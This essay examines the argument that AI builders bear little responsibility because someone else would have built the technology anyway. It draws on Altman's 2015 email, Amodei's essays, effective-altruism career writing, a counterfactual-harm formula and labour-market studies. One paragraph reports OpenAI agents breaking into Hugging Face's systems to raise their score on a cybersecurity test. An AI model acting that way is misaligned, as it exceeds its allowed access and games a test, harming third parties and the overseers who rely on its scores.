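# The Argument That Someone Else Would Have Built It Anyway

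## What the argument claims and who has used it

The replaceability argument is the claim that an act added little harm or good because someone else would have done much the same thing. Since the mid-2010s, people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to their own decisions to join or found an AI company, release a new system, or carry on when others ask them to stop. If they are right, they deserve far less blame for the harms of AI, and far less praise for its benefits, than their visible part in it suggests.

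An early use of the argument helped to start OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world while the staff earned startup-like pay. Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court record of Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman. The conversation led to OpenAI, which announced its plans that December, according to its own timeline. When Musk testified in April 2026, he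 traced the venture to an insult from the Google co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026).

In his email, Altman discounts the founders' responsibility for any harm but not their credit for any benefit. If nobody can stop AI, the founders of a new lab are not to blame for its existence. But the case for founding the lab depends on the belief that it matters who builds AI, so Altman could not also hold that OpenAI would change little. A lab that builds AI before Google does also builds it earlier than Google would have, unless the new lab slows Google down, for instance by hiring its researchers.

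### The three premises

Written out in full, and in the first person because that is how people use it, the argument has three premises:

1. If I had not done it, someone else would have.
2. They would have done it about as soon and in about the same way, and my act did not change what others did.
3. Only the difference I make counts for blame or credit.

The conclusion is that I bear little of either.

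People often state the first premise and leave the other two unspoken. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research lies behind tools such as ChatGPT, told the New York Times in 2023 that he regretted his life's work because bad actors could misuse it. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". That may well be true of Hinton's discoveries, but on its own it settles very little, because somebody else could have made them ten years later.

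The second premise is meant to close that gap, and it makes three separate claims. The first is about timing. If the substitute would have needed five more years, the actor is responsible for five years of difference. The second is about manner, because a substitute may be more or less careful. The third is about influence on others. A lab whose launch frightens its competitors into hurrying has changed the course of events, even if someone else would have built every one of its products. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concedes something close to this about his own firm in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

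The third premise is a moral claim, so no fact about labour markets or research could establish it. It is also stronger than what philosophers who work on replaceability usually defend. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) held that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration, and that it is often the dominant one in choosing a career. But he declined to defend taking "reprehensible" jobs, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, whatever good the salary might do. The argument requires making a difference to be the only consideration, so someone could grant the first two premises and still think it wrong to take part.

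Direct impact is what a person or lab visibly brings about, regardless of what others would have done. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, treated counterfactual impact as the true measure of a decision's consequences. In MacAskill's example, Sophie, a doctor working for a charity in a poor country, saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired a slightly less efficient doctor who saved nine. Her direct impact is therefore ten lives a week, and her counterfactual impact is one.

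The same subtraction applies to harm. MacAskill next imagines Sophie as an engineer at a petrochemical company whose emissions speed up climate change. If the company would otherwise have hired another engineer and emitted just as much, her counterfactual harm is roughly zero, though her direct part in the emissions is the same as anyone else's would be in that job. The result depends on what the replacement would have done. If the charity's second choice would have saved only two lives a week, Sophie's counterfactual impact there would have been eight lives a week, and it would be odd to call her replaceable.

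### From weapons to career advice to AI

The argument is much older than AI. Philosophers have long used weapons work as a standard example. In 1975 Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job in chemical and biological warfare because someone else will do it otherwise. Around 2012 the reasoning entered career advice through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. *The replaceability effect*, published in March 2012 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, made the case for harmful but lucrative jobs. Todd's thesis and MacAskill's paper gave the idea an academic form, and it spread widely enough that Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, which attacks it, described it as a commonly listed "core idea" of the movement. By July 2015, 80,000 Hours was apologising for having sometimes presented the idea too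 simply, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. Nothing in the email Altman sent Musk two months earlier suggests that he took the argument from this literature, and he could easily have thought of it himself, as could anyone in a competitive field.

### Four forms of the argument in AI

In AI the argument is mostly about frontier labs, which are companies or company divisions that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their work is roughly of two kinds. Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems more powerful, as when an engineer finds a way to train a larger model on the same chips. Safety work mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI systems. Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to do what is mostly safety work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described a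 role helping to design the character of the company's model, Claude. But safety work can also make AI more powerful, so a safety researcher may use the argument as an excuse too. The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* praises the labs' safety research but warns that a lab will also use whatever it can from that research to make AI more powerful.

The most familiar form of the argument is about taking a job. An engineer joins a frontier lab and reasons that the lab would otherwise have hired the next candidate on its list, who would have written much the same code. The reasoning is the same as in the petrochemical case. In a variant, the engineer adds that the next candidate would have cared less about safety, and so claims to have done some good rather than just little harm.

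A founder who uses this argument to justify starting a lab needs a larger substitute, another company with comparable money, staff and ideas. Altman could point to Google. Amodei's account of Anthropic also starts from a world where many actors could build powerful AI, but he draws a bolder conclusion. He writes that a company which built carefully and led others to imitate it could leave the total risk lower than if it had never existed. He is therefore claiming a large and beneficial counterfactual impact. That is compatible with believing that others would have built AI anyway, provided that founding Anthropic changed how labs build AI much more than how fast they build it. Whether it did is a question of fact, and his remark about acceleration shows he recognises that speeding up development could do harm.

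When a lab releases a model, the substitute is a rival's model that is nearly ready, so the excuse is better when the gap between labs is shorter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. On those figures, a release might bring a capability to the public only a few months early. Amodei cited them for a different purpose, to show that Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks was a real sacrifice. A few months can be trivial historically but still decide which lab wins customers, so a release may well change what rivals do next.

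The last form of the argument comes from a lab that declines to stop. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Amodei wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

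Events later that year challenged this form of the argument. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He then told a podcast that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the autumn Amodei was also arguing for a slower pace, though he still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Both men still accepted the first premise, but they now treated the speed of development as something that companies and governments could change.

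Lifland (2026) went further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calling for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that an American offer of a deal was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. His plan also takes into account that someone else might build the technology anyway, but he thinks negotiation might prevent that.

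An employee can be replaceable when the lab is not, and vice versa. Suppose a lab has a hundred good applicants for an engineering post. Whoever takes the post adds little, but the lab itself may have drawn in money that no one else would have raised, or set off a race that no one else would have started. The employees' replaceability does not excuse the lab, nor does the lab's importance show that each of them mattered. The opposite case arises when skill is scarce. According to a Brookings commentary, a technologist once said that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art AI model. The number has grown since, but in the commentary's view very few people could push the frontier further. Losing one of them might hurt a lab badly, while closing the lab might matter less if the same people moved to a competitor and continued their work.

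### Blame for some, credit for others

People would not need an excuse for speeding up AI if everyone thought faster progress was better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a case for slowing down that explains why some people regret having sped it up. He cites the risks of losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He worries that precautions take time to develop and that AI, which now helps build its own successors, could advance faster than they do. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, spent learning to make them behave as intended, could greatly reduce the danger. On that view, someone who brings a dangerous capability forward by a month leaves others a month less to prepare for it.

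Delaying AI can also harm people. In the same essay, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. People who give most weight to such losses want AI sooner, so for them the argument takes away credit for building it rather than blame. A researcher who finds a cure a week before rivals would have can take credit only for the lives saved in that week, though that may still be a great many.

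In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, argue that AI will inevitably come to do whole jobs without human help, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. They think this will be good, citing medical cures and material abundance, and they choose to hasten it. They close with an advertisement for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". The advertisement makes sense only if the engineers would change when automation arrives, so the founders' case for hiring depends on the timing being open, even if the outcome is certain.

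## Measuring a contribution against what would have happened without it

The counterfactual impact of an act is V₁ − V₀, where V₁ is the value of everything that happens in the world if someone acts and V₀ is the value of everything that happens if they do not. The impact is negative if the act does harm on balance. Only one of these two histories takes place, so at least one of the two values is an estimate.

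Both histories include more than the job or product in question. If an engineer turns down a frontier lab, V₀ includes whatever the engineer does instead, the work of the person the lab hires, and the loss of that person's work elsewhere. Each subtraction also measures the effect of only one decision. Two founders who were both indispensable to a company can each count its whole value as their impact, so individual impacts can add up to more than the total.

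### Existence, timing and quality

The word "anyway" in "someone else would have built it anyway" conflates the first premise, that the thing would exist, with the second premise's claims about its timing and quality. A speaker can be right about one of these claims and badly wrong about the others.

Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. The online essay *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses this example to separate a discovery's influence on later work from the value of a particular person having made it. The discovery of oxygen had a huge influence on chemistry, but going by those dates, Scheele brought it forward by only two years, so the value of his contribution is the value of having the discovery two years earlier.

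In other cases, someone else would have done the work, and the only question is how well. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a hypothetical bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The injured person survives with permanent spinal damage, but would have recovered fully if the paramedics had treated them. The bystander's direct impact is a life saved, but the counterfactual impact is a spinal injury. Founders can make the same mistake, since a new project may stop someone else from starting a better one.

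### A formula for added harm

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to build a system that would do an amount of harm H. Let p be the chance that someone else builds it if the lab does not, and H′ the harm that the other version would do. Let d be the number of months by which the other version would come later, and c the harm that each month of earlier arrival adds. The harm the lab should expect to add by building is then:

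added harm = (1 − p)·H + p·[(H − H′) + c·d]

The first term covers the case where nobody else builds the system, so the lab has added all of H. The second covers the case where somebody else does, so the lab has added only the difference in harm between its version and the substitute, plus the harm from having the system d months sooner.

For illustration, if H and H′ are both 100, p is 0.9, d is 6 months and c is 2, the first term is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the second is 0.9 × (0 + 12) = 10.8, for a total of 20.8. So a lab with a 90% chance of being replaced by an equally careful one still adds about a fifth of the harm. Roughly half of that comes from timing, which a founder leaves out by asking only whether the technology would exist anyway.

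Now let the substitute be more reckless, with H′ at 130. The second term becomes 0.9 × (−30 + 12) = −16.2 and the total is −6.2, so the lab does good by building. Other values of p give the following results:

| Chance that another builds it (p) | Equally harmful substitute, no delay | Equally harmful substitute, 6 months later | Substitute 30% more harmful, 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 56 | 41 |
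| 0.9 | 10 | 20.8 | −6.2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 12.9 | −16.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 12 | −18 |

The bottom figure in the "no delay" column represents the replaceability argument in its pure form, which requires that someone else would certainly have built the system just as carefully and just as quickly. If that person would have taken six months longer, 12% of the harm is still attributable to the original builder.

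A founder's claim to do good by building holds only if the rival would have been considerably worse. With p at 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the substitute has to be about 23% more harmful before the lab breaks even. With p at 0.5, it has to be more than twice as harmful, because the lab has to make up for an even chance that the system would never have existed.

The formula is a simplification, and it fails for long delays. At 2 units a month, a delay of more than 50 months would attribute more harm to the lab than the system causes in total. c must therefore fall as the delay grows, and building the system thirty years later is close to never building it. The formula also has no term for the reactions of other labs, so H has to include any harm from those. The formula works equally well for benefits, with good in place of harm. For people who mainly want cures sooner, c is negative.

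### What a head start is worth

What matters is how long the cause of the harm is delayed, and that can be much longer or shorter than the gap between two launches.

A contribution's effect can last longer than the time until someone else would have made it, because later work builds on earlier work. The LessWrong post *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* opens with the natural view that a discoverer probably had little counterfactual impact if someone else would have made the discovery shortly afterwards. A passage in the same discussion gives a reason to doubt this, using the example of a field that makes one important discovery a year, each worth $1 billion a year, and has to make them in order. Someone who makes the 2025 discovery in 2024 also brings every later one forward by a year. The world is then always one discovery ahead of where it would have been, and it gains $1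 billion a year for as long as the sequence lasts.

AI fits that picture in part, since labs use each generation of models to help build the next. But a lab can also lose time on one step and keep working on the others. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay. It estimated that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research. If it kept doing so throughout the period in which AI comes to automate its own development, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

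Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate delays to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They find this disappointing and explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Still, a short wait repeated for every model produced several times as much delay as a single six-week pause. These figures are medians or single results from models with many debatable assumptions, and they concern labs that hold back for a while, not labs that never existed. But they do show that calendar time is an unreliable guide to d. If a rival's system came six months later but the dangerous milestone moved by only half a month, the total in the first worked example would fall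 from 20.8 to 10.9.

### Comparing a lab with its substitute

The case for a careful lab rests mostly on H′. Amodei writes that how companies build AI "matters enormously", and he points to safeguards against misuse, care in training, and the willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong. These are reasons to think that a careless substitute would do more harm, and his warning about authoritarian powers implies that some substitutes would do much more.

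The blogger Scott Alexander adds that a careful lab can use a head start to reduce harm. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against the view that companies worried about AI must stop on their own and raise the alarm, whether or not the race would go on without them. If governments fail to agree on a global pause, Alexander wants the cautious companies to stop together once they are close to superintelligence. They would use their lead, perhaps two or six months, for research into making AI behave as intended, and release their system just before less careful rivals caught up. Under this plan, the months in d still add harm through earlier arrival, but the lab also uses them to lower H.

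The lab may not have those months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month, but thinks it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If so, those rivals' current behavior is a poor guide to H′, because they would have behaved worse had Anthropic never existed. Current behavior is also a poor guide for any rivals that Anthropic has pushed into hurrying, since they would have behaved better without it.

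The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Alexander's plan, though careful in tone, amounts to the same thing as openly domineering talk of winning the AI race, because in both, people who think they are the good guys conclude that they should build dangerous technology faster. The conclusion could still be true, since some labs surely are more careful than others. But if two labs each believe that the other would do 30% more harm, at least one of them is wrong, and both have a commercial reason to believe it. A lab's opinion of its own carefulness is therefore weak evidence about H′. Outside comparisons of what labs test, disclose and hold back would be better evidence.

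### Chains of replacement

The effect of taking a job also depends on what the person who would otherwise have been hired does instead. MacAskill's calculation for Sophie, the charity doctor, subtracts the nine lives a week the next candidate would have saved from the ten she saves, but leaves out what that candidate does instead. The definition on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, also compares a worker only with the next most likely candidate. 80,000 Hours' *Just what is making a difference*, an early post that the organisation now marks as out of date, concluded from this kind of reasoning that most people in competitive ethical careers make a difference of "almost zero".

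Todd called this the Simple Analysis in his 2012 thesis, and criticised it for ignoring what he called the Iteration Effect. If Sophie takes the post, the doctor who would otherwise have taken it works elsewhere and displaces another person, who displaces another. Todd's Sophisticated Analysis counts the effect at each step.

Extending MacAskill's example shows how much this changes. Suppose the doctor who would have saved nine lives a week in Sophie's job moves to a second charity, which would otherwise have hired a doctor who saves eight. That third doctor goes to a clinic that would otherwise have had nobody. With Sophie in the field, the three doctors save ten, nine and eight lives a week, or 27 in total. Without her, the other two save 17 and the clinic has no doctor. Sophie's counterfactual impact is therefore ten lives a week, the same as her direct impact, because her taking the job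 puts one more doctor to work.

If the third doctor gives up medicine instead, the totals are 19 and 17, and Sophie adds two lives a week plus whatever good the third doctor does in a new career. Her effect therefore depends mostly on where the chain of displacement ends. It is larger when the people she displaces stay in useful work and one of them fills a post that would have stood empty, but small when someone soon leaves for a job of no particular value. Later displacements may also matter less if displaced people settle for less important posts.

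An engineer who joins a frontier lab to do capabilities work starts a chain of the same kind. If the runner-up takes a similar job that a second lab had been unable to fill, the industry gains one capabilities engineer. The first engineer has then added about a full engineer's worth of acceleration, even though the first lab would have hired someone just as good. If the runner-up goes to a bank instead, they add nothing to AI, so the simple comparison is roughly right. If they take up safety work that nobody else would have done, that work may offset some of the harm.

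80,000 Hours mentioned such chains in its first post on unethical industries, but said their effects were small in a field as competitive as banking. Each step does have a small effect, because the candidates are nearly equal, but the total effect may not be small. The post's stronger point was that the alternative job would also have started a chain, so a full comparison has to include both. An engineer who would otherwise have joined a rival lab may change very little by choosing one lab over the other.

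In the podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd argues that someone who takes a job to do good adds roughly one useful worker to the world, whether or not someone equally good would otherwise have taken it. If someone would have, that person is now free to do other valuable work, and if nobody would have, the newcomer's work is all additional. Arden Koehler replies that this fails when good openings are scarce, since whoever takes the last one frees nobody for anything comparable. Todd agrees, but notes that the displaced person could still earn money and donate some of it. His argument also requires the displaced person to care about the same problems, since someone who doesn't will probably do something else entirely.

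Todd argued in the thesis that the consequences of doing a job, after accounting for replacement, typically decide which career is ethically preferable. If so, a mistake about the chain can lead someone to choose the wrong career.

### How sure anyone can be

People who say that someone else would "almost certainly" have done it rarely say whether they mean a chance of 90% or 99%. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplies the first term of the formula by ten, from 1 to 10. If the substitute would have been just as quick and careful, that term is the entire added harm. In the case with a six-month delay, the total rises less sharply, from 12.9 to 20.8, because the harm from early arrival hardly depends on p.

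Doubt about p usually pushes the estimate up. If a founder thinks p is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.7, the average is 0.845, which makes the first term 15.5. A probability cannot go above 1, so someone who starts near the top can be underestimating p only slightly but could be overestimating it by much more. Vitalik says he has only medium confidence in his own views and thinks that anyone with more than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy". That is too strong as a rule for every question about AI, but it is a fair warning to anyone whose excuse depends on p being 0.99.

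The value of p also depends on what "it" is. In his email to Musk, Altman meant AI in general, for which p may well be close to 1. The chance that someone else would have started a well-funded nonprofit rival to Google in 2015 was surely much lower. Describing the act more broadly raises p, but it also widens the range of possible substitutes, shifting more of the uncertainty to d and H′. It is a mistake to take p from the broad description and then assume the short delay and close resemblance of the narrow one.

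Historians face a similar problem. *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (2024) argues that scholars have worried too much about which changes to the past are suitable to imagine, and that working out what would have followed is the more serious difficulty. We can easily suppose that Altman never sent his email, but it is much harder to say where OpenAI's researchers would have worked, what Google would have done without a new competitor, and whether someone else would have founded a similar lab in 2017.

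It is harder to estimate what would have happened otherwise when the decision is larger. A lab that is about to hire someone usually knows who came second, and 80,000 Hours suggests that candidates ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. A lab that releases a model often sees a rival's model appear soon afterwards, but it may not know whether the rival hurried because of the release. When someone founds a lab, there is no runner-up to compare it with, and each year other people make more decisions that might have gone differently without the lab.

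Even for ordinary jobs, the estimates are rough. In MacAskill's example, 90% of Sophie's work would have happened without her, but when he compares charity work with donating in general, he assumes 50%, which he calls conservative. Using 50% for Sophie would multiply her impact by five. He acknowledges in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in his example, but says this does not affect his philosophical point.

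By 2020 Todd had kept rough notes for years on how to do the calculation, but had not made them publishable. In the conversation with Koehler and colleagues, he divided counterfactual impact by direct impact. A doctor whose operations save 100 lives, but who changes the outcome for only ten people, scores 10%. To estimate that figure, he would look at how much an extra worker achieves compared with the average one, how wages and hiring adjust, whether some people achieve far more than their pay reflects, and what displaced workers go on to do. For the adjustment of wages and hiring alone, he guessed an average correction of one half, which Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". Todd advised spending more effort on easier questions, such as how well a job suits you and how much good the organisation does.

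That is reasonable advice for someone choosing between two good jobs, where a factor of two may matter less than the difference between the organisations. It does not help to excuse a harmful job. As 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2015, replaceability shows only that a person's impact is smaller than it looks, and half of a great harm is still a great harm. The excuse works only if the remaining share is close to zero, which is harder to establish the less anyone knows about what would have happened otherwise.

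## Whether another person would have filled the job

In most labour markets, economists would expect one more person willing to do a kind of work to increase the number of jobs in it, but by less than one. The extra person pushes the wage down very slightly, so some employers create posts and some people already in the field leave for other work. Someone who turns down a job at a frontier lab tends to assume instead that the lab will hire the next candidate, and that the industry will end up with as many engineers as before.

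### How many jobs one more worker adds

An elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity when a price changes by 1%. If employers hire 2% more people when wages fall by 1%, the elasticity of labour demand, e_d, is 2. If the same fall in wages makes 1% of workers leave the field, the elasticity of labour supply, e_s, is 1.

Suppose one more person joins a field of N workers, and the wage falls by a small fraction x. Employers now want e_d·x·N more workers than before, while e_s·x·N of the existing workers leave. The market settles when the number of new posts equals the one newcomer minus the leavers:

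e_d·x·N = 1 − e_s·x·N

Solving for x gives x = 1/[N·(e_d + e_s)]. Putting this back into the left-hand side gives the number of jobs the newcomer adds:

jobs added = e_d / (e_d + e_s)

N cancels out, so the size of the field makes no difference. With e_d at 2 and e_s at 1, the newcomer adds two-thirds of a job. In a field of 3,000 people, the wage falls by about 0.011%, employers create two-thirds of a job, and a third of a worker leaves. With e_d at 1 and e_s at 3, the newcomer adds only a quarter of a job, because workers leave much more readily than employers hire.

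The rest of the newcomer's contribution is the replacement rate, the share that others would supply if the newcomer withdrew. It is 0.33 in the first example and 0.75 in the second. The pure form of the replaceability argument holds only if the rate is 1. Under the formula, that requires either that employers ignore wages when deciding how many people to hire, or that the slightest change in pay would attract or drive away an unlimited number of workers.

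These fractions are averages over many cases, since nobody creates two-thirds of a job. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, 2014), published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a newcomer who lowers an hourly wage from $15.01 to $15.00. If there is a 50% chance that this leads an employer to hire one more person, the newcomer adds half a job on average. Employers may well ignore a one-cent change, but if 1,000 extra workers would affect the market, each has, on average, a thousandth of the total effect.

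The formula also accounts for replacement chains within the field, because a runner-up who takes a job at a second lab still counts as employed. It leaves out what people displaced from the field do instead.

The difficulty is that economists seldom know the elasticities for a particular occupation. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites two studies of how nurses respond to the wages of a single hospital. One put the elasticity of supply between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other put it at about 0.1. If e_d were 1, a newcomer would add 0.21 of a job at the top of that range and 0.91 at the lower estimate. The analysis therefore works from the features of each market:

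| Type of job | Example | Jobs one entrant adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of places | Training posts for British barristers | Close to 0 | Qualified candidates already outnumber the places |
| Easily transferable skills | Banking, consultancy | Under 0.5 | Others move to different industries when pay falls |
| Strong preference for the field | Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Few people leave over a small drop in pay |
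| Highly specialised | GiveWell, a charity evaluator | Close to 1 | The employer cannot find enough suitable people |

The same career can fall under more than one of these headings. A student who takes a place at a British medical school adds no doctors, since the places are limited, but a qualified doctor who stays in the profession adds perhaps half a doctor. Likewise, at a frontier lab, an engineer who builds billing software could work almost anywhere, while someone who can manage a very large training run has few possible employers and few possible replacements.

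Kuhn uses a formula that is easy to confuse with this one because it contains the same two fractions. In Kuhn's formula, e_d/(e_d + e_s) is the share of the gains from an extra worker that goes to applicants, and e_s/(e_d + e_s) is the share that goes to firms. If e_d is 2 and e_s is 1, applicants would keep two-thirds of the gains. A worried engineer can't use these shares to work out how much more work a harmful industry will get done.

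Todd commented under Kuhn's post that one more worker adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. He also pointed out that the added job is worth less than the average one, because the thousandth doctor achieves less than the tenth. Even so, he did not think these reductions made anyone's direct contribution negligible.

### Employers that hire everyone who is good enough

Kuhn's main objection is that many firms do not have a fixed number of posts to fill. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, hires as many qualified people as it can find. Under this practice, called threshold hiring, the firm has one fewer employee if a qualified person stays away. Similarly, 80,000 Hours wrote in 2015 that a skilled job often stays empty when someone turns it down.

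Kuhn gives two reasons why a firm might behave like this. Technical talent may be so scarce that even much higher pay would not attract more, or the firm may be bad at deciding how much to spend on recruitment. In the labour formula, the first reason means that e_s is close to zero. The second means that e_d is close to infinite, because the firm takes every qualified applicant at the going wage. Either way, the newcomer adds about one job.

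Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had written his own analysis of replaceability, asked in the comments, "how did this threshold get set?" A firm wants to hire anyone who will earn it more than they cost. In finance, what a new trader can earn depends much more on how crowded the whole sector is than on how many traders the firm already has. So to people inside the firm, it seems to have a fixed standard and unlimited room. But the standard rises gradually as people enter finance and falls as they leave, which offsets part of each person's effect. Christiano therefore preferred to reason from elasticities, even when a firm sincerely says that it hires everyone who is good enough.

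Kuhn had also argued that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out what would have happened otherwise. Christiano agreed that hiring was opaque, but didn't see why that should favour the conclusion that one more applicant means one more person working. If we don't know how a particular firm will react, the ordinary economic estimate is still the best starting point.

I find no way for a threshold to stay fixed forever, so Christiano is probably right about the long run.

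But thresholds take time to move, so in the short run a good candidate who stays away may leave a gap. Anyone who expects the decisive years of AI to come soon should care more about the short run.

The labs' growth also counts against the idea that they have a fixed number of jobs. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees within one year, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. A company growing that fast can hire two good candidates instead of choosing between them, at least until it runs short of managers or chips.

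### How much better the new hire is

The labour formula treats all workers as equally good. To drop that assumption, let k be the number of jobs the newcomer adds, a the newcomer's output, and b the output of the people who get displaced. The industry gains a and loses (1 − k)·b, so:

added output = a − (1 − k)·b

If a and b are both 1, this equals k. If k is 0.25, a newcomer who is 10% better than the people displaced adds 0.35, and one who is three times as good adds 2.25. The result therefore depends mostly on the elasticities for an ordinary engineer and mostly on the gap in ability for an exceptional one.

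How much a large number of applicants narrows the gap between the best and the second best depends on how ability is distributed. If ability is spread evenly over a fixed range, the average gap is a tenth of that range with nine applicants and a hundredth with 99. If it instead follows an exponential distribution, which has a long tail, the average gap stays the same however many people apply. The gap may therefore be much larger among a hundred applicants to lead a research programme than among a hundred applicants for a web development job. Employers also make mistakes. A lab that cannot tell its two finalists apart will hire the weaker one about half the time, and will then be worse off than if that person had not applied.

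### What happens when a scientist dies

Nobody can watch the same lab both with and without a given researcher. Economists have come close by studying what happens after researchers die, because the deaths are mostly unrelated to how the field is doing.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so the outsiders added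 more papers than the collaborators cut. Within five years, the outsiders' increase had fully made up for the collaborators' decline.

The outsiders mostly came from other fields, drew on different literature, and wrote more than their share of highly cited papers. The economists found little sign that stars had used their power over grants or journals to keep people out, so they think the outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star.

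This is good evidence that a field can survive the loss of its leading figure, and may even benefit, but weaker evidence that the leading figure was replaceable. The counts exclude the star's own papers, so we can't tell from them whether the outsiders also made up for those. The work changed direction too, so the star had influenced what the field studied. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where costs are so high that a few large teams make up the field. Frontier AI is much closer to that than to most of biology, because an outsider needs a great many chips to pursue a new idea about training the largest models, whereas one with a new idea about proteins can apply for a grant.

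Other studies also found damage to close colleagues. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, found that after 112 academic stars died suddenly, their collaborators had a lasting 5 to 8% decline in publications, adjusted for quality. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, did not limit their study to stars. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had the same number of patent applications, then compared the co-inventors of the two groups.

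Eight years after an inventor's death, surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less than they otherwise would have, a loss of roughly $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was down 15%. Other inventors at the same firm did no worse, and were slightly more likely to have a job and to patent, perhaps because they took over the dead inventor's resources or chances of promotion. The loss was greatest for people who had worked closely with the inventor. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners gradually learn to work well together, and that a survivor cannot quickly rebuild that kind of partnership with someone new. Losing a partner who earned much less than the survivor had no significant effect, although the estimates for such pairs are imprecise.

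An ordinary engineer has more in common with the workers in *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024), which examines about 34,000 unexpected deaths at German firms with fewer than 30 employees. In the first year after a death, firms had on average 0.34 fewer workers than similar firms where nobody had died. The gap was 0.12 in the second year and too small to detect after that. So firms did find replacements, but slowly and at an estimated cost of 65% to 278% of the dead worker's annual pay. Workers were hardest to replace where few others nearby had the same skills.

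For a top researcher, these findings suggest a large effect on close colleagues and the direction of research, and a smaller, less certain effect on the total amount of research. For an ordinary engineer, they suggest that the employer will fill the gap within a year or two. They do not show that the industry as a whole will fill it, since the employer may hire the replacement from a competitor, leaving a gap there.

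All of these studies also concern people who were already doing the job. A candidate who turns down an offer has not yet built any shared experience with the team. An engineer who resigns after five years therefore probably sets a lab back more than an equally able one who never joined, and has less reason to believe that leaving would change nothing.

### Pay and poaching at AI labs

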